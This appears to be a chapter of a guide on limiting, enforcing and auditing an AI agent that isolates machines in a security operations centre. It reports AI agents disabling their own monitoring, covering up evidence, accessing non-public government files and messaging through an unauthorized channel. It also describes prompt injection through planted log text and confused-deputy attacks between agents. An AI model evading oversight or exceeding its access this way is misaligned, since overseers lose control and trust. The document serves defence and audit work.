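| Reviewers stop opening the evidence | The request already shows enough |

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of reflexive clicking, although most prompts are probably for safe commands. High acceptance can also look like success. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts in a working SOC reused an AI companion's output in more than 90% of cases, but that figure does not measure how carefully they checked it.

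Review times are easier to interpret when the firm compares them with the difficulty of the request. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed about half a minute for office tasks, so a manager who approves a server isolation in four seconds has probably not read the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise for more complex actions. Expired requests are a more direct problem. If a third of server requests expire, the timeout determines the outcome in those cases, even if the rule assigns the decision to the duty manager.

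The best check is to plant a few wrong requests and see whether reviewers refuse them. The firm must ensure that approving one has no effect, and pause the test during a real attack. A small test proves little, since a reviewer who misses a quarter of wrong requests still has about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of good decisions. A manager judged by the number of refusals can raise it by refusing isolations the firm needs.

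## Enforcing the limits and changing them on evidence

### Why an instruction is not a limit

The quickest way to apply the example firm's rule would be to add it to the agent's instructions: "Never isolate a server without the duty manager's approval." The agent would probably comply most of the time, but nothing else would stop the isolation if the AI model mistook a server for a workstation, gave the instruction too little weight after a long investigation, or followed text that an attacker had planted in a log. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

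Software outside the model enforces the limits by checking each action before it runs and allowing only those that pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check should happen when the agent calls a tool. The exact action and its target aren't known until then. Giving the agent a password with broad access at the start of a job bypasses the check.

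The rule is still worth including in the agent's instructions because the agent will then propose fewer forbidden actions, and the duty manager will get fewer phone calls.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the agent concludes at 3 a.m. that ORD-01, the order server, has ransomware.

The agent first signs in with its own account. The sign-in identifies the agent but doesn't authorize it to isolate a server. If the firm later uses the same agent to remove phishing emails, that workflow needs a second account with different permissions. If both workflows shared an account, a malicious email could steer the agent into isolating computers, which it never needs to do when removing emails. The software that starts each workflow should assign the account, because an agent that can choose its own account can choose the one with more permissions.

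Next, the agent submits a structured request containing the action, the target and the evidence. Policy software looks up ORD-01 in the firm's asset list, finds that it is a server and holds the request for approval. The software must classify the target from the list, not from the agent's description. In the design that *Agenra* (2026) describes, the agent may request actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals. *PocketAgents* (2026) uses a similar boundary for defensive agents. They investigate and submit structured reports, and a separate file limits what they can request in those reports.

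*Agenra* concedes that a policy check cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. The check also has to cover every other action that has the same effect as a restricted one, such as blocking ORD-01 at the firewall.

The duty manager's approval then has to apply only to this one action. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a list of permitted tools that includes one for sending money. Once that tool is allowed, the model can choose any recipient. The policy software should therefore store the action, the target and an expiry time with each approval, and reject anything that doesn't match.

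*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that goes further. A separate program, the custodian, holds the passwords, so the agent never has one to misuse. The custodian compares the agent's request with what the user approved and carries out the matching operation itself.

Even an exact approval can lead the firm to isolate the wrong machine. This happens if the approval names a network address and the network gives that address to another computer before the command runs. To prevent this, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey identifies the target before authorising the action and checks it again when the action takes place. The example firm can get most of this protection by identifying each machine by its permanent device number.

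After approval, the policy software sends the command to the security product. The product may time out without reporting whether ORD-01 is now isolated, so the software should check the server's state before trying again. *Agenra* counts each attempt against the agent's quota even if the outcome is unknown. The firm's limit of ten workstations an hour should work the same way, because otherwise the agent could exceed it when the product isolates machines but reports errors.

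The policy software, not the agent, writes the log entry and stores it where the agent cannot edit it. The entry should contain the agent's account and model version, the request and the evidence for it, the policy version, who approved the request and when, and the result. The software should also log refused and expired requests, since a sudden rise in refusals may be the first sign that someone is manipulating the agent.

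Undoing the isolation requires a separate command with its own permission. The command must work while the agent is switched off, because the person reconnecting a server may have just stopped the agent that isolated it. According to the firm's row, the help desk can reconnect a workstation within ten minutes. The firm should time this on a spare machine, ideally at night.

If the policy software breaks down, the agent's requests should fail. Analysts can still isolate machines by hand, so the firm keeps control but responds more slowly until someone repairs the software.

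### Agents that call other agents

Suppose the firm's IT department runs a maintenance agent that is allowed to shut down servers. The response agent, which is not allowed to isolate ORD-01 on its own, tells it, "ORD-01 is infected, shut it down." The maintenance agent has permission, so it shuts the server down. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

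The remedy is for each request to carry the limits of whoever made it, and for each hand-over to be able only to narrow them. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey do this with signed credentials, which make it mathematically infeasible for an agent to add permissions when it passes a task on. The signature doesn't make the original permissions sensible, though, so if an AI model set them too broadly, the credential still grants too much access.

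Many products cannot read such credentials yet. The example firm could instead require a person's approval whenever the maintenance agent receives a request from another agent.

### A stop control that somebody has tested

The firm's row lets the duty manager switch the agent off. But a pause button in the agent's console may only prevent new investigations. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent can continue with delegated work after the first has changed its plan, and that a delayed action can run after its approval is no longer valid. A full stop has to block new actions at the policy check, empty the queue, cancel unused approvals, withdraw the agent's credentials and end any work it has handed to other agents.

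This is harder when several teams share an agent. Switching off the maintenance agent would also stop IT's routine work. One system in the survey lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. The duty manager's stop would then cancel what the response agent had delegated, while IT's own jobs would continue.

A useful test of the stop control needs three spare computers. The tester lets the agent start isolating the first, queues the second for isolation, and has the agent delegate the isolation of the third. Then the person who would be on duty at night presses stop, and the tester measures how long it takes for all isolation activity to end.

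Stopping the agent does not reconnect isolated machines, so the control should also list those that are still isolated. Stopping it also leaves fixed automation running, such as the security product's preset responses, which may need a separate switch. The firm could reasonably let the contractor's night analyst stop the agent too, since a mistaken stop only means that people approve isolations until morning.

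### Agent-Lock

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes Agent-Lock, a design for a policy check in a SOC. The agent must submit each proposed action in a fixed format that includes the target, the evidence and a plan for undoing the action. A rule engine then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person.

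The design has three stages. Before the agent reads a log, software removes text that looks like an instruction and labels each piece of text with its source. When the agent proposes an action, the engine compares it with the asset list, staff roles, maintenance windows and approved changes, and checks whether the evidence comes from a source that has proved trustworthy. The last stage applies rules to sequences of actions. For example, more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds go to a person, and no sequence may disconnect the monitoring or login systems.

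The strictest rule protects "Tier 0" machines, such as the servers that handle everyone's logins. The agent may never isolate them or shut them down, and any machine missing from the asset list counts as Tier 0. Addington proves that an attacker cannot get around this rule by manipulating a log entry, because the rule does not use the logs. The proof depends on correct labels and on tools that do only what they are supposed to do. Labels can be out of date, since Agent-Lock copies the asset list once an hour.

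A flat block would be too strict for the order server because the duty manager may need to isolate it. The firm would want Agent-Lock to pass requests to isolate it to a person.

Addington tested the design with GPT-4 on 50 artificial incidents, running each five times:

| Result | Agent alone | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats handled correctly | 98% | 96% | 94% |
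| Wrong or destructive action on harmless activity | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action in trap cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

The traps contained injected instructions or faked evidence implicating the organisation's own systems. Checking only the format barely helped, because a harmful request can still be correctly formatted. Agent-Lock also blocked 6% of valid actions. The checks took 54 milliseconds on average, while GPT-4 took two to five seconds to respond, so the delay they add is not a good reason to omit them.

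These tests covered only the second stage, so the limits on sequences remain untested. When Addington switched off the check on evidence sources, 8 of 10 injections succeeded. That is far more than one would expect given the 22% failure rate of an agent with no protection, even though the 22% also includes five traps of another kind. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the case for a fixed rule on Tier 0 machines doesn't depend on them.

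### Raising and lowering the level

Enforcement keeps the agent within its grant, but the grant itself may be too generous or too tight. The firm can widen it in steps:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the firm can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trial without effect | Record which machines it would isolate | How its verdicts compare with those of analysts |
| Supervised use (L2) | Isolate after approval | Whether its requests are clear and the tools work |
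| Limited autonomy (L3) | Isolate two workstations an hour alone, later ten | Whether staff notice and undo mistakes in time |
| Withdrawal | Return to L2 or lower | Whether the cause was the agent, its data or its limits |

During the trial, analysts must decide before they see the agent's verdict. Bono's phishing experiment showed how readily analysts miss a threat once an agent has called it harmless. A third person should investigate cases where the agent and the analyst disagree, and check some where they agree, because both may be wrong. A trial cannot show how an attacker reacts to a real isolation.

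In supervised use, an approval records only what the reviewer thought at the time, so the firm should not count every approved isolation as correct. It needs a later verdict, made after somebody has examined the machine, and "unknown" must be an allowed verdict.

Only the accountable person should be able to raise an agent's level, but anyone on duty should be able to lower it. A lower level takes effect only when somebody changes the settings, so the firm should measure the time from the mistake to that change. If the change takes a week, the agent has an extra week of authority that the firm meant to withdraw.

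A single mistake does not always justify withdrawing a grant. In the earlier cost example, a wrong workstation isolation cost $500, while a slow response to a real attack cost $20,000. A firm that returns to slow approvals after one wrong isolation may lose more than it saves. The row therefore sets the trigger at ten wrong workstation isolations in a quarter, about 3% of the agent's proposals, but at one for servers. Withdrawal should apply only to the grant that failed. The agent can keep reading logs on its own while people approve its isolations.

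### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has isolated 100 workstations and a later review finds that every isolation was right. The agent might be perfect, or it might sometimes make mistakes and have been lucky so far.

Let q be the probability that an isolation is wrong, and assume that the cases are independent. The chance of n correct isolations in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

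(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

With 100 clean cases the limit is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%. At the example firm, 100 cases would take a month to accumulate and 300 would take three months, if every proposal leads to an isolation. An agent with an error rate above 3% would produce 100 clean cases less than one time in twenty. The 3% is an upper limit, and the actual error rate may be much lower.

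The same arithmetic applies to Agent-Lock's two scores of 0%. They come from 30 different incidents, so the upper limit on each true rate is about 10%. Running each incident five times adds little evidence, because the repeats are not new cases.

If the agent makes one mistake in n cases, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 4.7% for 100 cases. The firm must not discard that record and start counting again. An agent that is wrong 3% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through any given 100 cases without a mistake, but it will eventually do so if the firm keeps restarting the count.

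Servers need a separate count. Suppose three of the 100 monthly proposals concern servers. A quarter without errors then gives the firm nine clean cases, which put the exact upper limit on the error rate at 28%. The break-even probability for the order server, ORD-01, was 0.80, so the agent may be wrong at most 20% of the time before acting alone costs more than asking a perfect reviewer. To show that the error rate is within 20%, the firm would need 14 clean cases, or about five months' worth, and most of them would probably concern servers that matter less than ORD-01.

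### Correlated cases, missed attacks and unnoticed mistakes

The bound assumes that cases are independent, but security alerts rarely are. If one piece of malware infects 60 workstations and the agent correctly isolates all of them, it has made roughly one correct judgement, not 60. Errors can cluster in the same way, since a faulty software update could make the agent wrong 60 times in an afternoon.

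Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of cases:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of isolations per incident, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within an incident are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the firm's 100 isolations came from 20 incidents with five machines each, and ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 33 and the limit rises from 3% to 9%. The firm cannot estimate ρ from a record that contains no mistakes, so the cautious choice is to count incidents instead of machines, which gives a limit of about 15%.

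Research datasets have the same problem. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) has 794 test cases built from 129 incident patterns. A perfect score would give an upper limit of 0.4% on the error rate if all the cases were independent, but 2.3% if only the patterns were independent. In the *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* benchmark, one detection rule produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts.

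Like a precision figure, a record of isolations leaves out the attacks that the agent dismissed. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts is of limited help because real attacks are so rare. If the agent dismisses 10,000 alerts a month and an analyst finds no attacks in a random sample of 300, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share that were attacks is about 1%, so the agent could still have missed 100. Simulated attacks are a better test. If the agent catches all 100 independent simulated attacks, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3%, though only for attacks like those in the test.

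Finally, some wrong isolations go unnoticed. An employee whose laptop loses its connection may restart it later and never report the problem, or IT may rebuild the laptop without checking whether it had malware. If staff notice only a share d of the mistakes, the chance that a case produces a noticed mistake is qd, and the limit becomes 3/(nd). If staff notice half the mistakes, the limit for 300 clean cases doubles from 1% to 2%. The firm can estimate d roughly by thoroughly examining a random sample of isolated machines.

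### What benchmarks measure

Published benchmarks show which mistakes to look for, although they cannot replace the firm's own record. Few let an agent carry out containment. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) did so in a simulator where the attacker advances while the agent investigates. Four models each faced 40 attacks. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of them, DeepSeek 3.2 in 65%, Gemini 3 in 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%.

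Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless targets about four times for every ten correct actions. DeepSeek 3.2 earned the highest overall score despite its 65%, because the scoring capped the penalty for wrong actions and imposed none for missed containment. A buyer who compared only the overall scores would have picked it. All four models are now old, and the simulator covers one common type of attack, so these rates are weak evidence about a current product. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test that would deduct points for both wrong and missing containment.

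Other benchmarks test only the agent's verdict. Begimher and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, tested their own agent. It recognised 97.1% of attacks but mistook 85 of 319 harmless alerts for attacks. In the malicious-file category, the closest to the example firm's workflow, it mistook more than half of the harmless alerts for attacks. An agent that isolated a computer on each of those verdicts would be a nuisance, but the same agent could be very useful at L1 or L2, where an analyst rejects the false alarms. By contrast, GPT-5 recognised nearly all false alarms in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which used 135 alerts from two public datasets.

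*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found the opposite weakness. It tested five standard designs for a GPT-4.1 agent on a replayed four-day attack, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

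The researchers then built a version in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. Dismissing an alert required stronger evidence than escalating it. This version missed 3.1% and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It used the same model as before, so a firm should test the whole agent rather than rely on the model's reputation. The alerts came from a single attack scenario, and the agents took no containment actions.

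Two benchmarks examine longer investigations. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models disk images of hacked computers. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for finding the problems and 65.7% for planning the repairs, but its average excludes one of the ten scenarios because it refused that one. No model fully solved any scenario. The models typically found what the alerts pointed to but missed changes that had raised no alert, and their plans often removed the malware without replacing the stolen passwords. Every computer in the test was compromised, so the scores don't measure false alarms. The models also did not carry out their plans.

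In Wang, Li and colleagues' *APTInvestBench* (2026), eleven models searched logs for the steps of complex attacks. On average, they retrieved enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the steps that the logs could prove, but cited enough in their reports for only 25.0%. GPT-6-Astra retrieved enough for 80.3% when it had all the logs. A duty manager who reads only the report before deciding on approval will not see evidence that the agent found but left out. The agents had read-only access, so the benchmark does not test whether they would have isolated the right machines.

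### Expiry dates and new versions

A grant can become unsuitable without a visible mistake. The firm may move its order system to a different server, or the help desk may lose the night shift that used to reconnect laptops. An expiry date forces somebody to review the grant. The example firm's row expires after six months, and the accountable person must then renew it based on the agent's recent record.

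If nobody renews the row, every grant above L2 should fall back to L2, where the workflow continues but a person has to approve each action. This is inconvenient enough to get attention, but it could be harmful during an attack, so the accountable person needs a reminder some weeks before the expiry date. The policy software should contain the date and apply the change automatically, because an expiry date that exists only in a document has the same weakness as a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions.

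The right interval between reviews depends mainly on blast radius and on how quickly evidence builds up. The firm collects about 300 cases a quarter, so six months is long enough for workstations. A yearly review would suit a workflow with few cases and small consequences.

A new model version should reopen the grant immediately, because the clean record belongs to the old version and the choice of model can greatly affect performance. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports discovery rates of 52%, 32% and 18% for three different models using the same prompt, taken from a working security review agent. The task was not SOC work, and only the difference between the highest and lowest rates is statistically significant.

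Newer versions are usually better. In *SecRespond*, Claude Opus's planning score rose from 56.4% to 58.0% to 65.7% over three releases, but Kimi's fell from 50.7% for K2.5 to 43.0% for K2.6. Even a version that is better on average may make new mistakes on the firm's own machines, so the firm should retest the agent whenever it is upgraded, but need not distrust it.

Changes to the logs should also reopen the grant, because the agent can start to miss different evidence while its average score stays almost the same. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the network logs and kept the computer logs, the share of attack steps that the reports properly supported fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But for 35.5% of the steps that the earlier reports had supported, the new reports no longer cited enough evidence, even though the remaining logs still contained it.

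A firm that reopens a grant doesn't have to start from nothing. It can run the new version on last quarter's alerts, without letting it act, and have analysts examine every case where its decision differs from the old version's. If the differences look harmless, the firm can run the new version at L2 for a few weeks to find problems that old alerts cannot reveal, such as a request format that the policy software rejects.

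This only works if the firm knows the version has changed. The contract should require the vendor to announce new models and, if possible, let the firm stay on the current one for a while. If the vendor refuses, the firm can run the same 50 test alerts every week and look for sudden changes in the answers.

Frequent model updates also restrict how much evidence the firm can gather. With a new model every month and about 100 cases in between, even a perfect record can't bring the upper limit on the error rate below 3%. For workstations, that means about $15 in expected losses per isolation, which the firm can easily accept. For servers, the firm would see about three cases before the count restarts, so the approval gate has to stay.

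## How an auditor would test the rule

An auditor checks whether the agent and the people around it followed the rule. This is separate from the agent's accuracy, which the firm can measure by counting right and wrong isolations. An agent that isolates a healthy laptop within its limits has made a mistake but still followed the rule. Isolating a server without approval breaks the rule, even if the agent was right that the server was infected.

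### Fixing the scope and the criteria

The auditor first agrees with the firm on which agents, workflows and dates to cover. At the example firm, the scope might be every isolation from July to September, including those carried out by the security product's preset responses. If the firm leaves the preset responses out, the auditor has to note this in the report, because readers would otherwise assume that the audit covered them.

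The criteria are the versions of the row that applied during those months. The evidence is the dated history of the row and of the policy software's settings, with the accountable person's signature on each change. To test the criteria, the auditor works out what a breach of each sentence in the row would look like in the log. A typical finding is that somebody raised the hourly limit from five to ten in August and overwrote the old row, so nobody can establish which limit applied in July. The firm can add a contract or a published standard to the criteria, but neither will specify who may approve the isolation of ORD-01.

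### Finding agents and actions missing from the list

A sample drawn from the policy log cannot contain an action that nobody logged, so the auditor needs a second record that the policy software did not write, such as the security product's own list of isolations. Suppose that list contains 322 isolations for the quarter. If 300 match entries in the policy log and analysts made another 15 by hand, the remaining seven need an explanation. The old script that once shared the agent's service account may still be running, or a vendor update may have switched on a new preset response.

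Whole agents can be missing too, so the auditor looks for them in the identity system's list of accounts, invoices from AI vendors and network connections to AI services. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named owner, an approval record and a list of its credentials.

The list should also include channels between agents. Goli cites an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, into agents that OpenAI was testing. About 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board.

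The auditor then compares each account's permissions with the row. This often reveals a power that the firm decided to remove but never did, such as the response agent's tool for changing permissions.

### Testing the design

People can follow a rule perfectly and still not prevent the harm it was meant to stop, so the auditor tests the rule's design. The auditor collects the row, the cost estimates behind it, the exception list and the policy software's settings, and works through awkward cases. For example, malware might appear on ORD-01 while the duty manager and the deputy are both unreachable, or the agent might block the server at the firewall instead of isolating it. For each case, the auditor decides what the row requires, then sends a harmless test request to see what the software does.

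At the example firm, this would produce at least one finding. The row lets the agent isolate workstations "above the confidence threshold", but the threshold's value is recorded only in a setting that an engineer chose during installation. The hourly limit may also be flawed. If it resets on the hour, the agent can isolate ten workstations at 10:59 and ten more at 11:01.

The auditor should not replace the firm's judgement about risk with their own. If the SOC manager has knowingly accepted that a mistake could stop 20 employees from working, the auditor may disagree, but the rule works as the firm intended. The auditor reports a finding if nobody can establish who accepted the risk or what estimate they relied on.

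### The record of one action

To check whether people and agents followed the rule, the auditor must be able to reconstruct an action without asking the agent about it. Suppose the agent isolated ORD-01 early one morning:

| Field | Entry | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | The response agent's own account; versions of the model and its instructions | Whether the grant covers this version |
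| Inputs seen | Each log, file and message, with its source and the time of retrieval | Whether an attacker could have written any of it |
| Rule applied | Policy version 12, server rule; the account's permissions and the asset list's entry for ORD-01 at 03:00 | Whether this was the current row and the right part of it |
| Approval and approver | The SOC manager on duty, 03:04, valid for ten minutes; a copy of the request as displayed | The duty roster, and whether approval came first |
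| Action | Isolate, with the permanent device number, 03:04:10 | Whether it matches the approval exactly |
| Result | Isolation confirmed, 03:04:18 | Whether the security product's own log agrees |
| Reversal | Reconnected by the duty manager, 03:41, with the reason | How long it took and who could do it |

The auditor needs the permissions and asset list entry that were in force at the time, because IT may have relabelled the machine since. Goli points out that a policy of minimal permissions does not prove that the agent had minimal permissions during an incident. Goli also accepts that a low-risk agent, such as one that summarises public documents, needs much less detail.

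Logs often include the agent's own explanation of why it acted, but this is weak evidence. A language model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match what led to the action. If planted text in a log misled the agent, that text may have shaped the explanation too. Explanations can also be incomplete. The agents that Wang, Li and colleagues tested cited far less evidence in their reports than they had retrieved. Asking the agent three months later produces even weaker evidence, because the vendor may have replaced the model, and a new model's explanation would only be a guess.

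The agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent wrote that ORD-01 had no scheduled maintenance, the auditor can check whether it opened the maintenance calendar. But the explanation cannot establish that the rule allowed the action, so the auditor also needs the policy software's record.

### Protecting the log

In a post from October 2026, METR argues that organisations should treat their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical, because these systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. People can also have a motive to hide such evidence, for instance a manager who approved a server isolation too late.

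The basic protection is to keep the log in storage that accepts new entries but no edits, run by an administrator who does not work in the SOC. The firm can add a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recomputing all the later fingerprints. The firm can therefore send the latest fingerprint every day to someone outside, such as the auditor, who would notice that a rewritten log no longer matches.

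A hash chain cannot show that an entry was never written, so the auditor still needs the security product's own list. To test the protection, the auditor asks a SOC administrator to try to delete a harmless test entry, then checks whether the attempt fails and whether anyone gets an alert. Quite often the administrator succeeds, and auditors also commonly find that the firm deletes logs after 30 days, which leaves two months of the quarter with no evidence. Whatever retention period the law sets, the firm should keep each quarter's logs until that quarter's audit is over.

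### How many actions to check

Software can check all 300 isolations for some requirements, such as whether the approval came before the action and whether the approver was on the duty roster. A person has to check others, such as whether a machine labelled as a workstation really was one and whether the approval request described the evidence fairly. The auditor does this for a sample of the isolations.

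If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen actions and finds no breach, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the breach rate is under 5%, using the same calculation the firm used for a clean record (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If the auditor finds one breach, the same conclusion requires a total sample of 93 actions with no further breach, and if the auditor finds two, it requires a total of 124.

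Extending the sample only after finding a breach lowers the test's confidence, because it gives the firm a second chance to pass. If the auditor stops at 59 after a clean result and otherwise continues to 93, a firm with a true breach rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92.5%. An auditor who expects to find a breach should commit to 93 from the start and accept at most one breach. In either case, the cause of the breach matters more than the count, because one mislabelled machine suggests that there are others.

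The auditor must choose the actions at random from the complete list. If the SOC manager picks the sample, the auditor can't use it to estimate a percentage for the whole list. Random selection also accounts for related alerts, as long as the claim is only about this quarter. If one outbreak caused 60 of the 300 isolations, a random sample still fairly represents all 300, but it is a poor guide to the next quarter, when there may be no outbreak.

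The auditor should examine every server isolation, along with every expired request, every use of the stop control and every change to the agent's autonomy level. About nine of the 300 isolations concern servers. If the agent made one of those without approval, a random sample of 59 would include it only 20% of the time. The percentage would also be misleading, since it gives an unapproved server isolation the same weight as an eleventh workstation in an hour. In a typical finding, the contractor's night analyst couldn't reach the duty manager and approved a server isolation without the authority to do so, though the analyst may well have been right about the malware.

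### Testing the stop and undo controls

Records of earlier tests are useful, but the auditor should also watch a test take place. The exercise with three spare computers works well for this if the person who is actually on duty at night takes part. The auditor checks each part of the stop separately, for example by trying to use the revoked credentials. While the agent is still off, the help desk reconnects a workstation, and the auditor compares the time this takes with the ten minutes given in the row. The most common failure is probably mundane, such as a night analyst who has the written procedure but no login for the console.

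A stop control helps only after somebody notices a problem. Goli contrasts two incidents from 2026. In one, an agent misbehaved during testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, where monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system and staff contained the incident within an hour. In the other, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but the agency responsible did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. An auditor can measure the response time at the example firm by starting one exercise without telling the analysts and timing how long they take to press stop.

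### Writing the report

Each finding must state the part of the rule that applied, what happened, the evidence and the likely cause. A finding might read, "On 14 August, the agent isolated FIN-07, a server, at 02:10. The duty manager approved the isolation at 02:26. The applicable row requires approval before isolation. The asset list described FIN-07 as a workstation." This shows that the fault is in the asset list, so telling the agent to be more careful would not fix it.

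The auditor's report must also distinguish between finding no breach and being unable to test for one. If the firm or its vendor withheld evidence, readers need to know whether that evidence mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside four large AI developers, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

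Firms often fix problems between the draft and the final report. The auditor should record the fix without deleting the finding. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of an Anthropic risk report, and directed readers to the original because it assessed the report as METR first received it.

### What differs from auditing ordinary software

An auditor can usually test a given version of the policy software with one attempt at each kind of forbidden action because the software, like a payroll program, does the same thing every time. The agent may respond differently to the same alert, isolating a computer on one run and asking for more logs on the next. If planted text fools the agent once in 20 attempts, a single test will miss the weakness 95% of the time. The auditor would have to repeat the test 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Checking first that the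 policy software would block the resulting action takes much less work.

If the vendor updates the model without notice during the quarter, the audit sample will cover two versions. Suppose the model changed in mid-August and 29 of the 59 sampled actions came afterwards. If all 29 are clean, the auditor can conclude only that the new version's breach rate is under about 10%. To find such changes, the auditor compares the version field in the log with the vendor's release notes and the results of the firm's weekly test alerts. Many logs, however, will record the product's name but not the model version.

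The vendor also holds some of the evidence, such as the instructions it adds to the model and the exact text the model received. The firm can demand this evidence only if its contract allows it. Testing the model alone doesn't replace testing the whole agent. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that reproducing a test may also require the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Few customers will get those. Without the vendor's records, the auditor can still check which requests reached the policy software and what happened to the machines, but won't know the reasons for those requests, and the report should say so.

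Finally, reading documents does not reveal weaknesses nobody knows about, so the audit needs people who attack the system. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and later one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, the attackers found new vulnerabilities both times, even though both companies have far more AI expertise than the example firm.

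A tester at the firm could phone the night analyst and pretend to be the duty manager, try to reuse an approval on a different target, or plant text in a spare computer's log that tells the agent to isolate a help desk machine. Like any penetration test, the exercise needs signed rules of engagement. The tester should record failed attacks as well as successful ones, because a finding that no attack succeeded means little if the tester tried only twice.

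### Who can be independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires an evaluator to have expertise in how AI evaluations can go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Few candidates for auditing a security agent meet all these criteria.

Internal auditors depend on the firm for their pay, but they can be independent of the SOC if they report to the board and had no part in writing the rule. They can also get the duty roster, the asset list and the night staff's account of events more easily than an outsider can. Their likely weakness is technical skill, since an auditor who normally checks expense claims may not know how to plant an injection in a log.

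The vendor's auditor can examine evidence the vendor withholds from customers, such as how it tests and releases new models. However, the vendor chooses and pays this auditor. The report also covers the service the vendor runs for all customers, so it cannot show whether the SOC manager at one customer approved an isolation in August.

A specialist evaluator knows how agents fail but has to learn how the firm works. It is also difficult to pay an evaluator without creating a conflict of interest. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for its work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. Critics of the arrangement still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government regulation instead. The example firm would almost certainly have to pay, but it could limit the conflict by letting the board's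 audit committee hire the evaluator and by fixing the fee in advance.

The evaluator's purpose matters as much as who pays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, does its work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and compares it to contract work. Such work can make a system safer, but a consultant who helps improve the firm's agent should not then audit it.

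For the example firm, it makes sense for internal audit to lead, with a specialist running the adversarial exercise. The vendor's audit report is then evidence only about the vendor's own systems.

### Access and redactions

An outside evaluator needs a contract that settles what they may see and publish. Anthropic announced such terms with METR in October 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These evaluators study the developers' models and safety practices, a much larger task than auditing one escalation rule, but like the rule's auditor, they have to report publicly on confidential records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the OpenAI agreements.

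| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people; roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use | Six weeks with selected models, transcripts and evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in predefined categories but cannot veto publication | OpenAI can request them for non-public information; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
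| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether it considers a redaction justified | Which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). EconoTimes notes that Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into a category. METR's right to criticise a redaction in public is therefore an important check.

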